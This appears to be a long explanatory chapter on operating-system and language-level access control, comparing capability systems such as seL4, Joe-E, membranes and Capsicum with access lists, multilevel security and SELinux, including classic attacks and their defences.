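A trusted manager program creates all the objects from untyped memory and gives each component a capability space and an address space. A component can use memory in its address space without holding a capability to the underlying frame, so the table lists the two separately. A notification is an object that one program uses to signal another.

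| Component | Capabilities it can invoke | Memory in its address space |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | network card's interrupt: acknowledge; "card" notification: wait; "file ready" notification: signal | card's control registers: read and write; input buffer: read and write; own code and working memory |
| Parser | "file ready" notification: wait; store's endpoint: call, without passing capabilities | input buffer: read; own code and working memory |
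| Store | store's endpoint: receive; reply object: answer the caller | records: read and write; own code and working memory |

The manager also gives each component's thread a scheduling context and keeps the original capabilities for itself.

Suppose an attacker takes control of the parser by sending a file that exploits a bug in it. The attacker can read that file and every later file that the driver puts in the input buffer. The attacker can also stop the parser from working or waste processor time, up to the parser's budget.

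The attacker can also send any message to the store. If the store accepts only requests to add records, the attacker can add false records or fill the storage space. If it also answers queries and deletes records on request, the attacker can read and delete records too. The table shows the parser's permissions, but the parser's authority depends on the store's code, just as Alice's authority over the accounts depended on the accounts program. A bug in how the store handles messages could give the attacker every permission in the store's row.

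The attacker cannot read the store's memory directly, alter the input buffer or operate the network card. The parser holds no untyped memory, so the attacker cannot create new threads or endpoints. If the same parser ran under a user's account on Linux without further restrictions, the attacker could open every file that the user could. Private data might still leave the seL4 device indirectly, because the attacker could copy somebody's file into a false record that another program might later send out.

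The manager can recover by revoking all capabilities derived from the untyped memory it used to build the parser. This destroys the parser's thread, address space and capability space, and the manager can build a new parser in the same memory. The store keeps running, but any false records remain in it.

The driver needs a precaution that the table does not show. Many network cards can write to memory without going through the processor, so the manager needs hardware that limits which memory the card can reach. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the driver could use the card to overwrite the other components.

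Building such a system by hand is laborious. Heiser's example has only five components but requires hundreds or even thousands of kernel objects. He recommends the Microkit, a set of tools that works from a file listing each component, its memory and its channels to the others. Because the components and channels are fixed before the system starts, developers cannot connect components while it is running, but they can inspect every permitted channel in one place. The file serves much the same purpose as a central policy, although the system enforces it through capabilities.

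### Tests and deployments

Engineers tested this kind of separation on the Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous Boeing helicopter, in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The original mission computer ran on Linux, and professional attackers broke into it easily. The engineers first placed the whole Linux system on top of seL4, which brought no security benefit. They then moved the networking software and the critical parts into separate components and left only the camera software on Linux. The attackers could do anything within that Linux system but could not get from it into the rest of the computer. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*, they also failed during a flight, although they began with full access to the camera feed. In 2021, hackers at the DEF CON conference failed to take over a small drone that ran seL4.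 These accounts come from seL4's developers and promoters, and failed attacks do not prove that no attack would succeed. However, the helicopter test did cover a case where an attacker already controls one component.

The Foundation also lists commercial products. MEP, a maker of voice communication equipment, uses seL4 in a system that lets air traffic and maritime controllers talk to pilots and ships' captains. Kry10 sells an seL4-based operating system for critical connected devices, and DornerWorks sells a tool for assembling systems of virtual machines on seL4. Neutrality, a Swiss company, is developing Atoll, a version of seL4 for data centres. The Foundation says that many other uses are not public, so the list cannot show how widely companies use seL4.

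Cars may account for the largest number of seL4 installations. Brecknell reported in *NIO announces seL4-based SkyOS operating system* that the Chinese carmaker NIO planned to release cars based on seL4 in 2024. NIO later said in a presentation that its ONVO L60 model had seL4-based software and that more than 600,000 NIO vehicles had SkyOS. That figure may include cars without seL4, because SkyOS is a family of systems. ChinaEVHome's *NIO’s SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025) describes four different kernels for different parts of a car, and NIO's slides show that one member of the family is based on Android.

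Proofcraft (2026), a company that verifies seL4, announced new proofs for 64-bit Arm processors and for the version with processor-time budgets. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* records three major releases in 2026. The third, version 17.0.0, fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel and in code that the proofs do not cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of these problems. The Foundation advised users to upgrade because the release contained security-relevant changes.

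## Least authority inside a program, in capability-safe languages

A kernel such as seL4 can stop one program from reaching another's memory, but it does not control how parts of the same program interact. Most programs include libraries by many authors, and on ordinary systems each library can use all of the program's authority. If an image viewer loads a plugin for a new file format, the plugin can read the user's files and use the network, although decoding a picture requires neither. *Robust Composition*, Miller's doctoral thesis (2006), proposes controlling access through the programming language, using references between objects as capabilities, so that separately written and possibly malicious components can cooperate without damaging each other.

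### When a reference is a capability

An object combines data with methods, which are operations that other code can call. To call a method, code needs a reference to the object. Like a capability, a reference identifies an object and allows its use, but it protects the object only under three conditions. The language must be memory-safe, so that a program cannot invent a reference. C++ does not meet this condition because it lets a program turn an integer into a pointer. Objects must be encapsulated, so that other code can reach an object's private data only through its methods. Finally, code that has received no references must have no way to reach files, the network or data that the rest of the program can change.

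Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010) illustrate this with a log object whose only method adds a line of text. In Joe-E, their restricted version of Java, a reference to the log is a capability to add lines and nothing more. A reviewer can read just the log's short definition to confirm that no code will delete or alter earlier lines. In full Java, the same definition guarantees very little, because a feature called reflection lets other code reach the log's private contents, and any code can open the log file by name. The reviewer would have to read the whole program to be sure that none of it does either.

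Miller's thesis lists every way an object can come to hold a reference. In the table, a text editor uses a spelling plugin on a document.

| Way | What happens | In code |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The plugin already holds the reference when the analysis starts | none |
| Parenthood | The plugin creates the document, and at first nothing else can refer to it | in the plugin: `document = new Document()` |
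| Endowment | The editor holds the document and creates the plugin with a reference to it | in the editor: `plugin = new Plugin(document)` |
| Introduction | The editor holds both and passes the document to the plugin | in the editor: `plugin.check(document)` |

Miller sums these rules up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no references between them and no third object that can introduce them, they can never interact. If a single object connects them, they can interact only as its code allows, so a reviewer can concentrate on that object. The rules do not cover plain data, so any object that can work out a number can have it, even if the number is somebody's private key.

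A reviewer can use the rules to map everything a piece of code might reach by following references from one object to the next. This map gives a limit on the code's permissions. Mettler and colleagues call it very conservative, because it assumes that each object will hand over every reference it holds. The reviewer can narrow the map by reading the code of the objects along the way, which gives a better estimate of authority.

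### What E and Joe-E removed

Miller points out that an ordinary program depends on what its language can do, while the security of an object-capability program also depends on what the language makes impossible. He and his collaborators designed E as a new language, so they could leave out forged pointers, access to another object's private data and changeable global variables. But E ran on the Java platform and could use Java's libraries, which contained many methods that gave access to the outside world. E's developers had to decide which of these to allow, a task known as taming.

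Joe-E starts from Java itself. A program called a verifier checks the source code and rejects anything that breaks Joe-E's rules. Code that passes is still Java and runs with the usual tools. The rules close the following routes around the references:

| What Java allows | How malicious code could use it | Joe-E's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opening any file by name | Read, change or delete files without holding a reference to them | Blocks the methods that do this |
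| Changeable global variables | Corrupt shared data or pick up a capability left there | Global variables must hold data that can never change |
| Reflection that ignores privacy | Read an object's private data | Blocks this use of reflection |
| Native methods, written in another language | Bypass all of Java's safety rules | Code cannot define them |
| Exceptions that carry references | Obtain a capability from an error report | Exceptions must hold only unchangeable data |
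| Finalizers, which run when the system discards an object | Rescue an object that failed its own checks | Code cannot define them |
| Continuing after an error such as running out of memory | Use an object that stopped halfway through a change | Code cannot catch such errors or run clean-up code after them |

The exception rule shows how hard these routes can be to notice. Suppose Alice calls Bob, who holds a capability that Alice should not have. Bob passes the capability to Chuck, who throws an exception that contains it. If Bob does not catch the exception, it reaches Alice, who can extract the capability, even though nothing in Bob's code shows that this could happen.

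Taming raises similar problems. Java's class for files has a method that returns the directory containing a file. Code can call it repeatedly to reach the top of the file system, so a reference to one file gives access to all of them. Another operation opens a named file inside a given directory, which is a sensible way to derive a weaker capability from a stronger one. But if the caller supplies an empty value instead of a directory, Java treats the name as a full path and opens any file. Joe-E blocks both methods and replaces the second with its own version, which first checks that the caller has supplied a directory.

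The image plugin can then run safely inside the viewer. The viewer gives it an array of bytes and receives an array of pixels. No capabilities pass between them, and the verifier checks that the plugin cannot store anything from one picture to the next. If the plugin is malicious, or a malformed picture exploits a bug in it, the plugin can return the wrong image. It can also run forever or use up memory, because Joe-E has no limits on computation like KeyKOS's meters and space banks.

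Caja, a Google project that began in 2007, brought the approach to JavaScript. Scripts on a web page normally share the page's contents and its access to the network, and one script can replace built-in operations that the others rely on. Caja translated third-party scripts into a form that could use only the objects the page gave them. Ihab Awad recalls in *Google Caja* that he had been struggling to decide whether sharing an item that contained someone else's item should also change the inner item's access list. Passing a reference avoided the question because there was no list to change.

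Hardened JavaScript, which grew out of the same line of work, relies on features that JavaScript has since acquired. It first freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so that no script can alter them. It then runs each piece of code in a compartment, which has its own set of global names. Code in a compartment can reach the network, for example, only if the compartment's creator has put a reference to the network there. Programmers can also freeze their own objects, and everything reachable from them, before sharing them.

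### Wrappers, revocable forwarders and membranes

A reference gives its holder full use of an object's methods, with no time limit. If that is too much, a programmer can put another object in between. The simplest such object is a read-only wrapper:

```
makeReadOnly(file):
    return new object with
        read():  return file.read()
```

The editor calls `makeReadOnly(document)` and passes the result to the plugin. The plugin can call `read` but cannot write, because the wrapper has no method for writing and keeps its reference to the file private. Mettler and colleagues suggest that class authors provide restricted versions like this, which they call facets, in advance, since programmers will otherwise skip the work. In their example, a queue comes with a facet that can add items but cannot remove them or look at what others have added.

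Programmers also have to be careful about what a wrapper returns. Mettler and colleagues describe a well-known kind of Java vulnerability in which a method returns an object's internal list of signers instead of a copy, so the caller can change the object by changing the list. Joe-E has an immutable list type that the object can return safely.

Adding a switch turns a wrapper into a revocable forwarder, which Miller calls a caretaker and credits to Redell's work of 1974:

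```
makeRevocable(target):
    enabled = true
    forwarder = new object that handles any call:
        if not enabled: fail
        pass the call to target and return the result
    gate = new object with
        disable():  enabled = false
    return forwarder, gate
```

The editor gives the plugin the forwarder and keeps the gate. The plugin can use the forwarder as if it were the document until the editor calls `gate.disable()`. After that, every call through the forwarder fails, including calls from any other code the plugin has passed it to. Miller uses this example to answer the claim that capabilities cannot be revoked.

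The forwarder works only if the target never reveals a direct reference. If the editor shares a folder this way and the plugin opens a file in it, the forwarder returns the real file, and the plugin can keep using that file after the editor has disabled the forwarder. KeyKOS's designers had warned about the same weakness in their intermediate objects. A membrane removes it by wrapping every reference that crosses in either direction:

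```
makeMembrane(target):
    enabled = true
    wrap(x):
        if x is plain data: return x
        return new object that handles any call:
            if not enabled: fail
            wrap each argument
            pass the call to x
            return wrap(result)
    gate = new object with
        disable():  enabled = false
    return wrap(target), gate
```

Suppose the editor gives the plugin a folder inside a membrane. When the plugin opens a file, the membrane receives the real file from the folder and returns a wrapped one. The plugin may then give the file an object of its own to receive notifications of changes, and the membrane wraps that object too. If a notification later includes a direct reference to the file, it goes through the wrapped object, and the membrane wraps the reference before the plugin receives it. All the wrappers share one switch, so one call to `gate.disable()`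 cuts off the folder, its files and the notifications.

This works even if the folder and the plugin are both malicious and try to stay in contact, as long as the membrane is their only connection. The membrane passes text and numbers through unwrapped, because it cannot take back information the plugin has already read. Miller also warned that this short version was not efficient enough for practical use.

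Programmers can use the same method to enforce rules specific to one program. Mettler and colleagues give the example of money in an online game. A reference to a `Currency` object lets its holder create money, while a `Purse` can only hold and transfer it. The transfer method checks that both purses use the same currency, that the amount is not negative and that the source contains enough. To check whether players can create money from nothing, a reviewer needs to read only those two classes, however many players there are and whatever code they run. The purse must keep its balance correct even when one of its users is malicious, a property Miller calls defensive consistency in his thesis.

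### How well the discipline has held

In 2002, David Wagner and Dean Tribble carried out the earliest substantial test, a security review of the DarpaBrowser. This web browser was written in E and designed to confine the component that displayed pages, even if that component was malicious. Combex, a company founded to commercialise E, had built the browser, and DARPA sponsored the review. The reviewers were not complete outsiders, since Tribble contributed to E and Wagner, whom Miller's group had persuaded that access lists and capabilities differ, later helped to design Joe-E.

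According to Mettler and colleagues, E's developers accidentally allowed a number of methods that broke the capability rules when they tamed the library. Such mistakes are serious because a single method, such as one that returns a file's parent directory, can undo the careful design of everything else. Mettler and colleagues checked each method before allowing it in Joe-E, but they thought they might have made similar mistakes and called the difficulty of taming a substantial weakness of their approach.

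According to ERights, the E project's website, the reviewers nevertheless concluded that the browser was a problem "at or beyond the state of the art in security" and that E's approach was promising, though many questions remained open. Their conclusion supports the design more than the implementation, because an attacker who found one of the unsafe methods would not have needed to defeat the rules for passing references.

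The evidence for Joe-E comes from its designers. They converted an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines and built Waterken, a server that runs web applications whose owners do not trust each other. They reported no serious problems from the language's restrictions. They also wrote more than 300 tests for the verifier, but these check only the rules the designers thought of, so they cannot rule out attacks the designers missed.

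*An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* examined 87 publicly available exploits against the Java platform, whose sandbox was supposed to let people run untrusted code safely. It traced them to nine weaknesses, including unauthorised use of restricted classes and confused deputies. Joe-E's rules address both of these problems, but comparing the two languages' security records would be unfair because attackers had far more reason to study Java. Joe-E also runs on the Java platform, so a flaw in the platform could defeat it too.

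Caja drew more attention from attackers and security researchers than E or Joe-E did. Both Google engineers and outsiders reported vulnerabilities in it. Google had stopped keeping Caja up to date with web security research by the time it retired the project in 2021. Caja had to account for every feature of JavaScript and of the browsers that ran it, and those features kept changing. A capability-safe subset of a language that keeps changing therefore needs maintenance for as long as people use it.

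Hardened JavaScript now has a more specific use in limiting the damage from malicious packages. JavaScript developers routinely build programs from hundreds of packages that strangers maintain. In 2018, an attacker took over maintenance of one of these, event-stream, and added code designed to steal from users of a Bitcoin wallet that included the package. In a talk titled *POLA Would Have Prevented the Event-Stream Incident*, Sills (2018), of the company Agoric, argued that a developer using compartments would have had no reason to give the package the wallet's keys or access to the network, because it needed neither to process streams of data.

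The makers of MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, apply this idea through a tool called LavaMoat. It runs each package in a compartment where the package can use only the global objects and other packages on its list. LavaMoat can draft these lists by scanning the code. This saves work, but it means a developer must still notice when an update adds network access to a package that never needed it. A compartment also gives less protection against a package that legitimately needs both secrets and the network. The event-stream argument relies on hindsight about a known attack, so it does not show how often developers would have drawn up the right list beforehand.

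### Libraries that assume ambient authority

Critics can object that a capability-safe language cuts programmers off from the software they already use. Existing libraries open files by name and keep mutable global variables, because their developers assumed any code could. Mettler and colleagues largely accept this objection. They say most existing Java code would fail Joe-E's checks, and code that happened to pass would often be structured in a way that kept it from benefiting. They expected only a fairly small share of the classes in Java's own library to be valid Joe-E as written.

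They reply that programmers can switch gradually. An existing Java program can load plugins written in Joe-E, or its developers can rewrite one module at a time. The remaining Java code keeps all of the program's authority and needs as much review as before, but there is less of it. In Waterken, about 13,000 lines are Joe-E and 4,000 are unrestricted Java. The HTML parser was well suited to conversion because it only has to turn text into a structure and needs no access to the outside world. Libraries whose main purpose is to use files or the network would need more redesign, because their callers would have to pass in capabilities that the libraries previously obtained themselves.

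Many programmers already use dependency injection, a style in which a component receives the resources it needs from its creator, because it makes the component easier to test and configure. Joe-E requires the same arrangement for security. Even so, Mettler and colleagues considered unfamiliar design principles the greatest obstacle to using Joe-E. They suggested that specialists could divide a large program into modules with little authority, and programmers with less training could then write the modules that were no longer critical to security.

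Capability-safe languages cannot force programmers to pass only the capabilities that code needs. *Objects as Secure Capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) reports that developers on Midori, Microsoft's cancelled research system, accumulated "big bags" of capabilities as their programs grew. Even reading the time required a capability on Midori. Code that receives such a bag can use everything in it, and a verifier like Joe-E's would report no violation.

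## The case for central policy

The "big bags" of capabilities on Midori grew because each programmer decided what to pass on without needing anyone else's approval. Advocates of central policy think an organisation shouldn't leave such decisions to programmers or to the users who run their code. They want an administrator who can find out who has access to a file, withdraw one person's access immediately, trace each action to a person, and impose rules that no program can waive.

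### Who has access

An access list makes it easy to find out who can reach a file, while a capability list makes it easy to find out what a user can reach. In *Improving Security and Performance for Capability Systems*, Karger (1988) argued that the first matters more. A security officer investigating a leak needs to know who could reach the leaked file, but users much less often want a list of everything they can reach. Karger thought this was why most commercial systems used access lists. A system that checks identity on every request can also log the user's name, whereas a KeyKOS service cannot tell who called it.

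Identity is still the official starting point for access control in the United States. The standards agency NIST publishes guidance on "zero trust", in which a firm does not trust a request merely because it comes from inside its own network. Instead, the firm judges each request by its context, including the requester's identity and role (NIST, 2023). NIST's *Architecture and Builds* explains that the agency began its example systems with identity-based controls because it considers them foundational. Proposals to give each AI agent its own identity extend this approach.

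Karger also doubted that capability systems limited programs as much in practice as in theory. On the CAP computer at Cambridge, a text editor should have received capabilities only for the files it was editing. But people wanted to type new file names while the editor was running, so it needed access to the user's directory, where it could look up any name and receive a capability for that file. A malicious editor could therefore access files that the user never meant to open. Karger thought that using capabilities properly demanded more discipline than most programmers and users would accept, but he did not blame capabilities themselves.

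### Multilevel security

Access lists don't stop malicious programs either. Suppose an officer who may read secret documents runs an editor that contains hidden code. The editor runs under the officer's identity, so it can copy a secret document into a file that everyone may read. A program that secretly does harm while doing useful work is called a Trojan horse. It succeeds because access is discretionary, meaning that the owner of a file, and any program running as the owner, can decide who else may access it.

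The American military wanted rules that did not depend on the owner. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace its concern with computer security to the shared machines of the 1960s, and treat the Bell–LaPadula model as the leading attempt to state the rules mathematically. The model gives every subject a clearance and every resource a classification, on the same scale of levels. It then imposes two rules:

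- **Simple Security Property.** A subject may read a resource only if the resource's level is at or below the subject's own.
- ***-property** (pronounced "star property"). A subject may write to a resource only if the resource's level is at or above the subject's own.

The *-property is meant to stop Trojan horses from passing information to a lower security level, which is why it forbids even a general to write to an unclassified file. The officer's editor runs at the secret level, so any hidden code in it cannot write to anything below that level. Information can still move to higher levels.

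An organisation sometimes has to move information to a lower security level, for example to publish a report after removing its secrets. Some programs therefore need an exemption from the rule against doing so, and Karger warned that their code requires the same verification as the kernel. Routine bookkeeping is also awkward, because a program that serves users at several levels must keep its usage records at the highest level or maintain a separate file for each level.

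### Boebert's attack and the reply

In 1984, Boebert argued that a system in which capabilities are the only control on access cannot enforce the *-property. Miller and colleagues retell his argument with two subjects and two segments of memory. Alice and the segment Low are at the lower level, while Bob and the segment High are at the upper one. A trusted program hands out capabilities according to the two rules. Alice receives capabilities to read and write Low and to write to High, and Bob receives capabilities to read and write High and to read Low. The attack then proceeds as follows:

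1. Alice takes her capability to write to Low and stores a copy of it in Low.
2. Bob reads Low, as he is allowed to, and obtains the copy.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses the copied capability to write it into Low, where Alice can read it.

The trusted program would have refused if Bob had asked it for a capability to write to Low. Instead, he receives the capability from Alice through shared memory. Each capability was legitimate when the program issued it, and nothing checks it again afterward.

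Miller and colleagues agree that the arrangement Boebert described fails, but reply that it lets capabilities travel wherever data does, and most capability systems do not. In KeyKOS and EROS, reading a number and reading a capability are separate operations that need separate rights. The trusted program can therefore let data cross between levels while keeping capabilities within them.

| Subject and segment | Boebert's arrangement | With separate rights |
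|---|---|---|
| Alice, Low | read and write anything | read and write data and capabilities |
| Alice, High | write anything | write data only |
| Bob, Low | read anything | read data only |
| Bob, High | read and write anything | read and write data and capabilities |

Alice can still store her capability in Low, but Bob has no right to take capabilities out of Low, so the second step fails. Both of the model's rules hold, and capabilities are still the only control on access. Shapiro and Weber later formally proved that separate controls of this kind are sufficient.

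Miller and Shapiro obtain the same result with a few lines of ordinary code, which they call a data diode:

```
makeDiode():
    value = 0
    writer = new object with
        write(n):  if n is not an integer: fail
                   value = n
    reader = new object with
        read():  return value
    return writer, reader
```

A trusted party gives the writer to the lower-level subject and the reader to the higher-level one, and makes sure that the two subjects have no other connection. Integers can then pass upwards, but capabilities cannot, and nothing can pass downwards. As with other wrappers, an analyst has to read the writer's code to confirm this.

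In a 2003 comment that Miller and Shapiro quote, Boebert called his paper "no more than an offhand remark" and said its significance was that it had prompted a paper by Kain and Landwehr. Miller and Shapiro found that Kain and Landwehr's only support for the same claim, as applied to object capabilities, was Boebert's paper.

His argument still holds for systems whose capabilities are plain strings of bits, such as Amoeba and Close's web-keys, because Alice can write her capability into Low as ordinary data.

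Designers can repair such systems only by adding a further condition for using a capability. Karger describes how Monash University did this. Each process has a lockword, a secret number that only the operating system knows, and the system combines it with the password in any capability for writing. A process that starts another adjusts the capabilities it passes on to suit the new process's lockword. If Bob's process picks up a writing capability from shared memory, combining the capability's password with his process's lockword produces the wrong password, and the write fails.

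### Checking again when a program uses a capability

Karger had reached the same objection independently and published his first paper on it shortly before Boebert's. His remedy, a design he called SCAP, makes a capability necessary but not sufficient for access. The processor can use a capability only after the kernel has loaded it into a small, fast store called a cache. When a program first uses a capability, the kernel compares the security levels of the user and the resource, looks for the user's name on the resource's access list, and refuses to load the capability if either check fails. Later uses go through the cache without another check, so the checks should add little overhead.

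In Karger's example, a user working at the secret level runs a program that analyses missile trajectories. The program already contains a capability to read and write an unclassified file. During this run, the kernel lets the program read that file but not write to it, so hidden code cannot use the file to leak the user's data.

Suppose instead that the program's author, who also works at the secret level, has hidden code in it that saves a copy of the user's capability in a shared file. When the author later tries to use the copy, the kernel refuses to load it because the author is not on the data's access list. But the hidden code can also copy the data itself into a file that the author may read, and the access list on the original does not prevent this. Karger's solution was to use mandatory rules alongside access lists and put the user and the author in different access classes.

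Karger also wanted programs written without regard to security levels to run unchanged. Hydra, an earlier capability system, could confine a program only by removing its right to write to objects it shared with others, even where the levels would have permitted it. An editor that saved its progress in such an object would stop working. Karger acknowledged that KeyKOS achieved confinement with its factories, but thought this made it much slower. A program at a high level could read low-level information only by calling a trusted filter in a separate domain, while under SCAP it could read the memory directly. Miller and colleagues answer that confinement is still possible, even if it is slow.

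Gong (1989), in *A secure identity-based capability system*, applied the idea to networks. He cited Boebert's paper as proof that a classic capability system could not enforce the *-property, and he put the identity of the holder into each capability so that the system could monitor, refuse and record every transfer. Sandhu and Suri (1991), in *A Distributed Implementation of the Transform Model*, extended his design. Their capability names a resource, lists some rights and ends with a seal:

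seal = f(subject, resource, rights, seed)

Here f is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the seed is a secret random number that the server keeps for each resource. When Alice sends a signed request with her capability, the server recomputes the seal from her identity and compares it with the seal in the capability. If Bob sends a copy of her capability, he has to sign the request as himself, so the seals differ and the server rejects it. Alice can give Bob access only by asking the server for a new capability sealed for him, and the server checks the central policy before issuing one.

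A central policy can require several people to cooperate. In Sandhu and Suri's example, a scientist who has written a document may release it only after a security officer and a patent officer have each approved it. Nobody can edit the document once it exists, so the approvals apply to the text the officers read.

Miller and colleagues regard extra checks of this kind as attempts "to fix problems that do not exist". That criticism is fair where a kernel can distinguish capabilities from data and the only aim is to enforce the *-property. It is less fair to Gong, who was designing for a network with no shared kernel, where capabilities are strings of bits. A seal also does not stop all sharing. Alice can still read a file and send Bob the text, which gives him the authority to read its contents without any permission to the file. Only a rule about where information may flow, such as the *-property,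 addresses that.

### Revocation

Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that with unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Once Bob has a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the creator of the resource. Miller and colleagues accept this but say it does not matter, because Alice can give Bob a capability to a revocable forwarder, which Redell introduced in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974). Once she switches the forwarder off, Bob still holds his capability, but it no longer gives him access to the resource.

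Jerry Leichter, writing on a cryptography mailing list in 2015, complained that Miller and colleagues cheat a little by answering every "capabilities can't do this" with an extension to the capability model. The complaint does not fit forwarders well, because Miller and Shapiro build theirs using only what Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design already provided. It does apply to some systems. CHERI is a design that protects memory with capabilities in hardware. *Capstone* (2023), a proposal for a new kind of processor, criticises CHERI-style capabilities because delegation generally cannot be revoked.

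An administrator still has two reasons to prefer an access list. First, Alice must set up a forwarder before she shares access. If she passed Bob a direct capability last year, she cannot insert a forwarder now, although a kernel such as seL4 can still revoke the capability because the kernel records where each one came from. Second, Alice controls the switch that turns the forwarder off. If she is away or colluding with Bob, the administrator can do nothing unless someone arranged beforehand for the administrator to have a switch too.

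Under SCAP, the administrator removes Bob's name from the file's access list and the kernel clears every cached entry for that file. The next time anyone uses a capability for the file, the kernel checks the list again. Nobody has to prepare for this or consent to it. Gong proposed exception lists for rapid revocation, and records of who passed a capability to whom so the system could revoke all the copies.

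Miller and Shapiro concede part of this. In their model, Alice can attach conditions to new access she gives Bob, but she cannot impose a rule that takes away rights he already has. An employer who has just dismissed Bob would want such a rule, but Miller and Shapiro say imposing it would violate Bob's own security. Someone who wants the rule has to build it in when the system first starts, or create a closed environment and make people leave their other capabilities outside, as a meeting might ask participants to leave their phones at the door.

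### Audit

Karger and Herbert wanted to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a file. Miller and Shapiro point out that forwarders defeat this. If Alice gives Bob a forwarder to the file, the list contains Alice and the forwarder but not Bob. Limiting what Bob receives is good practice, but it makes the officer's list less informative.

They conclude that the officer asked the wrong question. An investigation needs to establish authority, which no list of permissions can do. Access lists have the same limitation. In Anderson's bookkeeping example, Alice could change the accounts through the accounts program even though her name was not on the list for the data, so an officer who relied on that list would have cleared her.

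This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. An incomplete list of names still gives an investigator somewhere to start, and forwarders provide nothing equivalent. A forwarder can record each request, but if Bob has shared it with Ted, their requests look the same. Alice can make a separate forwarder for each person she deals with and hold that person responsible for whatever arrives through it. She then knows whom she trusted, but not who is using the access now. Nobody has a list of all the holders, and compiling one would mean reading every forwarder's code and asking each holder whom they had passed access to.

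### Type enforcement in SELinux

Ordered levels suit secrecy but not much else. For instance, they cannot express the rule that every document must pass through a labelling program before it reaches the printer. Boebert and Kain (1985), in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*, proposed type enforcement instead. It assigns each process to a domain and each resource to a type, and a central table states what each domain may do to each type. To enforce the printing rule, the table lets only the labelling program write files of type "labelled" and lets the printer read only that type.

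Ten years later, *Providing Policy Control Over Object Operations in a Mach Based System* (Minear, 1995) described a prototype version of Unix with mandatory control over every operation the kernel supports. The prototype separated the software that makes policy decisions from the software that enforces them, so that the policy would be easy to identify. The American National Security Agency brought this line of work to Linux as SELinux, released in 2000. Android and several widely used Linux distributions now turn it on by default.

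A typical SELinux rule for a web server looks like this:

```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t : file { getattr open read };
```

An SELinux rule lets processes in the domain `httpd_t`, where the web server runs, open and read files of the type `httpd_sys_content_t`, which the administrator gives to web pages. SELinux forbids anything that no rule allows. The file of encrypted passwords has the type `shadow_t`, and no rule lets the web server read that type. An attacker who takes over the server therefore cannot read the file, even if the server runs as root, the Unix account that ordinary permissions do not restrict. The owner of a file can still change its ordinary permissions, but a request succeeds only if both those permissions and the SELinux policy allow it.

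SELinux also controls the file descriptors that make Unix resemble a capability system. If one process sends another an open descriptor, the kernel checks whether the policy lets the receiver use that file. If the policy changes later, the kernel checks again at the next read or write. Like Karger's design, SELinux caches recent decisions to save time. Revocation is still incomplete, because a process that has already mapped a file into memory can keep using it there.

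An administrator can search the policy for every domain that may read `shadow_t`, and the system logs the requests it refuses. But the search lists kinds of program rather than people, and it covers only direct permissions. The rules are also coarse. The example above covers every web page on the machine and cannot limit the server to the page a visitor requested. On Fedora and Red Hat systems, the default policy mainly confines system services. Programs that users start usually run in the `unconfined_t` domain, where SELinux restricts them very little.

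## The case for adding capabilities to existing systems

SELinux's coarse rules don't suit a web browser well, because a browser handles text, scripts and images from many websites while acting for one user. In 2010, Fedora's policy put every sandboxed part of the Chromium browser in the same SELinux domain, so the part displaying one website could interfere with the part displaying another. In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) argued that access lists are meant to protect users from each other and mandatory rules to enforce an administrator's policy. Neither helps a programmer divide one program into parts with different authority. Capsicum lets programmers do this on Unix by turning file descriptors into fuller capabilities, and FreeBSD has included it since version 9.0.

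People who take this third position accept much of the argument for capabilities but don't expect anyone to abandon existing software to get them. They would rather convert programs one at a time, starting with those attackers are most likely to exploit.

### Capability mode and rights on descriptors

A process gives up its ambient authority by calling `cap_enter`, which puts it in capability mode. The kernel then refuses requests that identify resources by global names, such as file paths, process IDs or network addresses. The process cannot leave capability mode, and any process it starts is also in that mode. A process in capability mode can still use the descriptors it holds and receive others through a socket.

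An ordinary file descriptor often gives a program more authority than it needs. For example, a process with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's permissions. Capsicum lets a program wrap a descriptor in a capability that grants only selected rights, from a set of about 60 that includes reading and writing. A program can make a weaker capability from an existing one but cannot add rights.

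Capabilities can also cover directories. If descriptor 4 refers to /lib, a process in capability mode can use it to open libc.so.7, but the kernel rejects /etc/passwd and ../etc/passwd. The kernel thus handles "..", which programmers often get wrong when they check names themselves. The 2010 version rejected every path containing ".." because two cooperating processes could otherwise rearrange directories during a lookup and escape the permitted one.

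### Converting tcpdump and other programs

The program tcpdump displays network traffic, and attackers have repeatedly found bugs in the code that interprets packets. It opens the capture device first and then reads packets in a loop, so it is easy to convert:

1. The programmer adds two lines that call `cap_enter` just before the loop. An attacker who exploits the packet code can no longer open the user's files.
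2. The programmer lists the descriptors that the process still holds. One of them is the user's terminal, which an attacker could use to read keystrokes. A few more lines remove the right to read from it.
3. The programmer traces the program as it runs and looks for refused requests. Watson and colleagues found that tcpdump could no longer look up the names of machines, because a library waited until the first lookup to open its configuration file. They switched to a library that asks a separate local program to do the lookup.

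The change took about ten lines. FreeBSD 10 later enabled Capsicum by default, and FreeBSD also added Casper, a set of services that look up names and do similar jobs for programs in capability mode.

The compression program gzip was harder, because it opens new files as it works through the user's list. Watson and colleagues split it into a part that opens each pair of files and a sandboxed part that receives the descriptors and does the compression. This added 409 lines, or about 16% of the program. They at first forgot to pass the user's chosen compression level to the sandbox, which made the new version seem faster than the old one. The compiler could not detect the mistake, since both parts had a valid setting.

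The performance overhead was small. Using a capability instead of a plain descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation, which was 10% of the running time of one very short operation and a smaller share for the others. Starting gzip in a sandbox took an extra 2.37 milliseconds, which hardly mattered for files larger than about half a megabyte.

Chromium allowed a broader comparison, because its developers had used a different sandbox on each operating system.

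| System and method | Lines of code | What sandboxed code could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, access lists | 22,350 | Possibly contact any internet server; reach files on some USB sticks |
| Linux, restricted directory (`chroot`) | 605 | Use the network and some shared memory |
| Linux, filtered system calls (`seccomp`) | 11,301 | Read any file |
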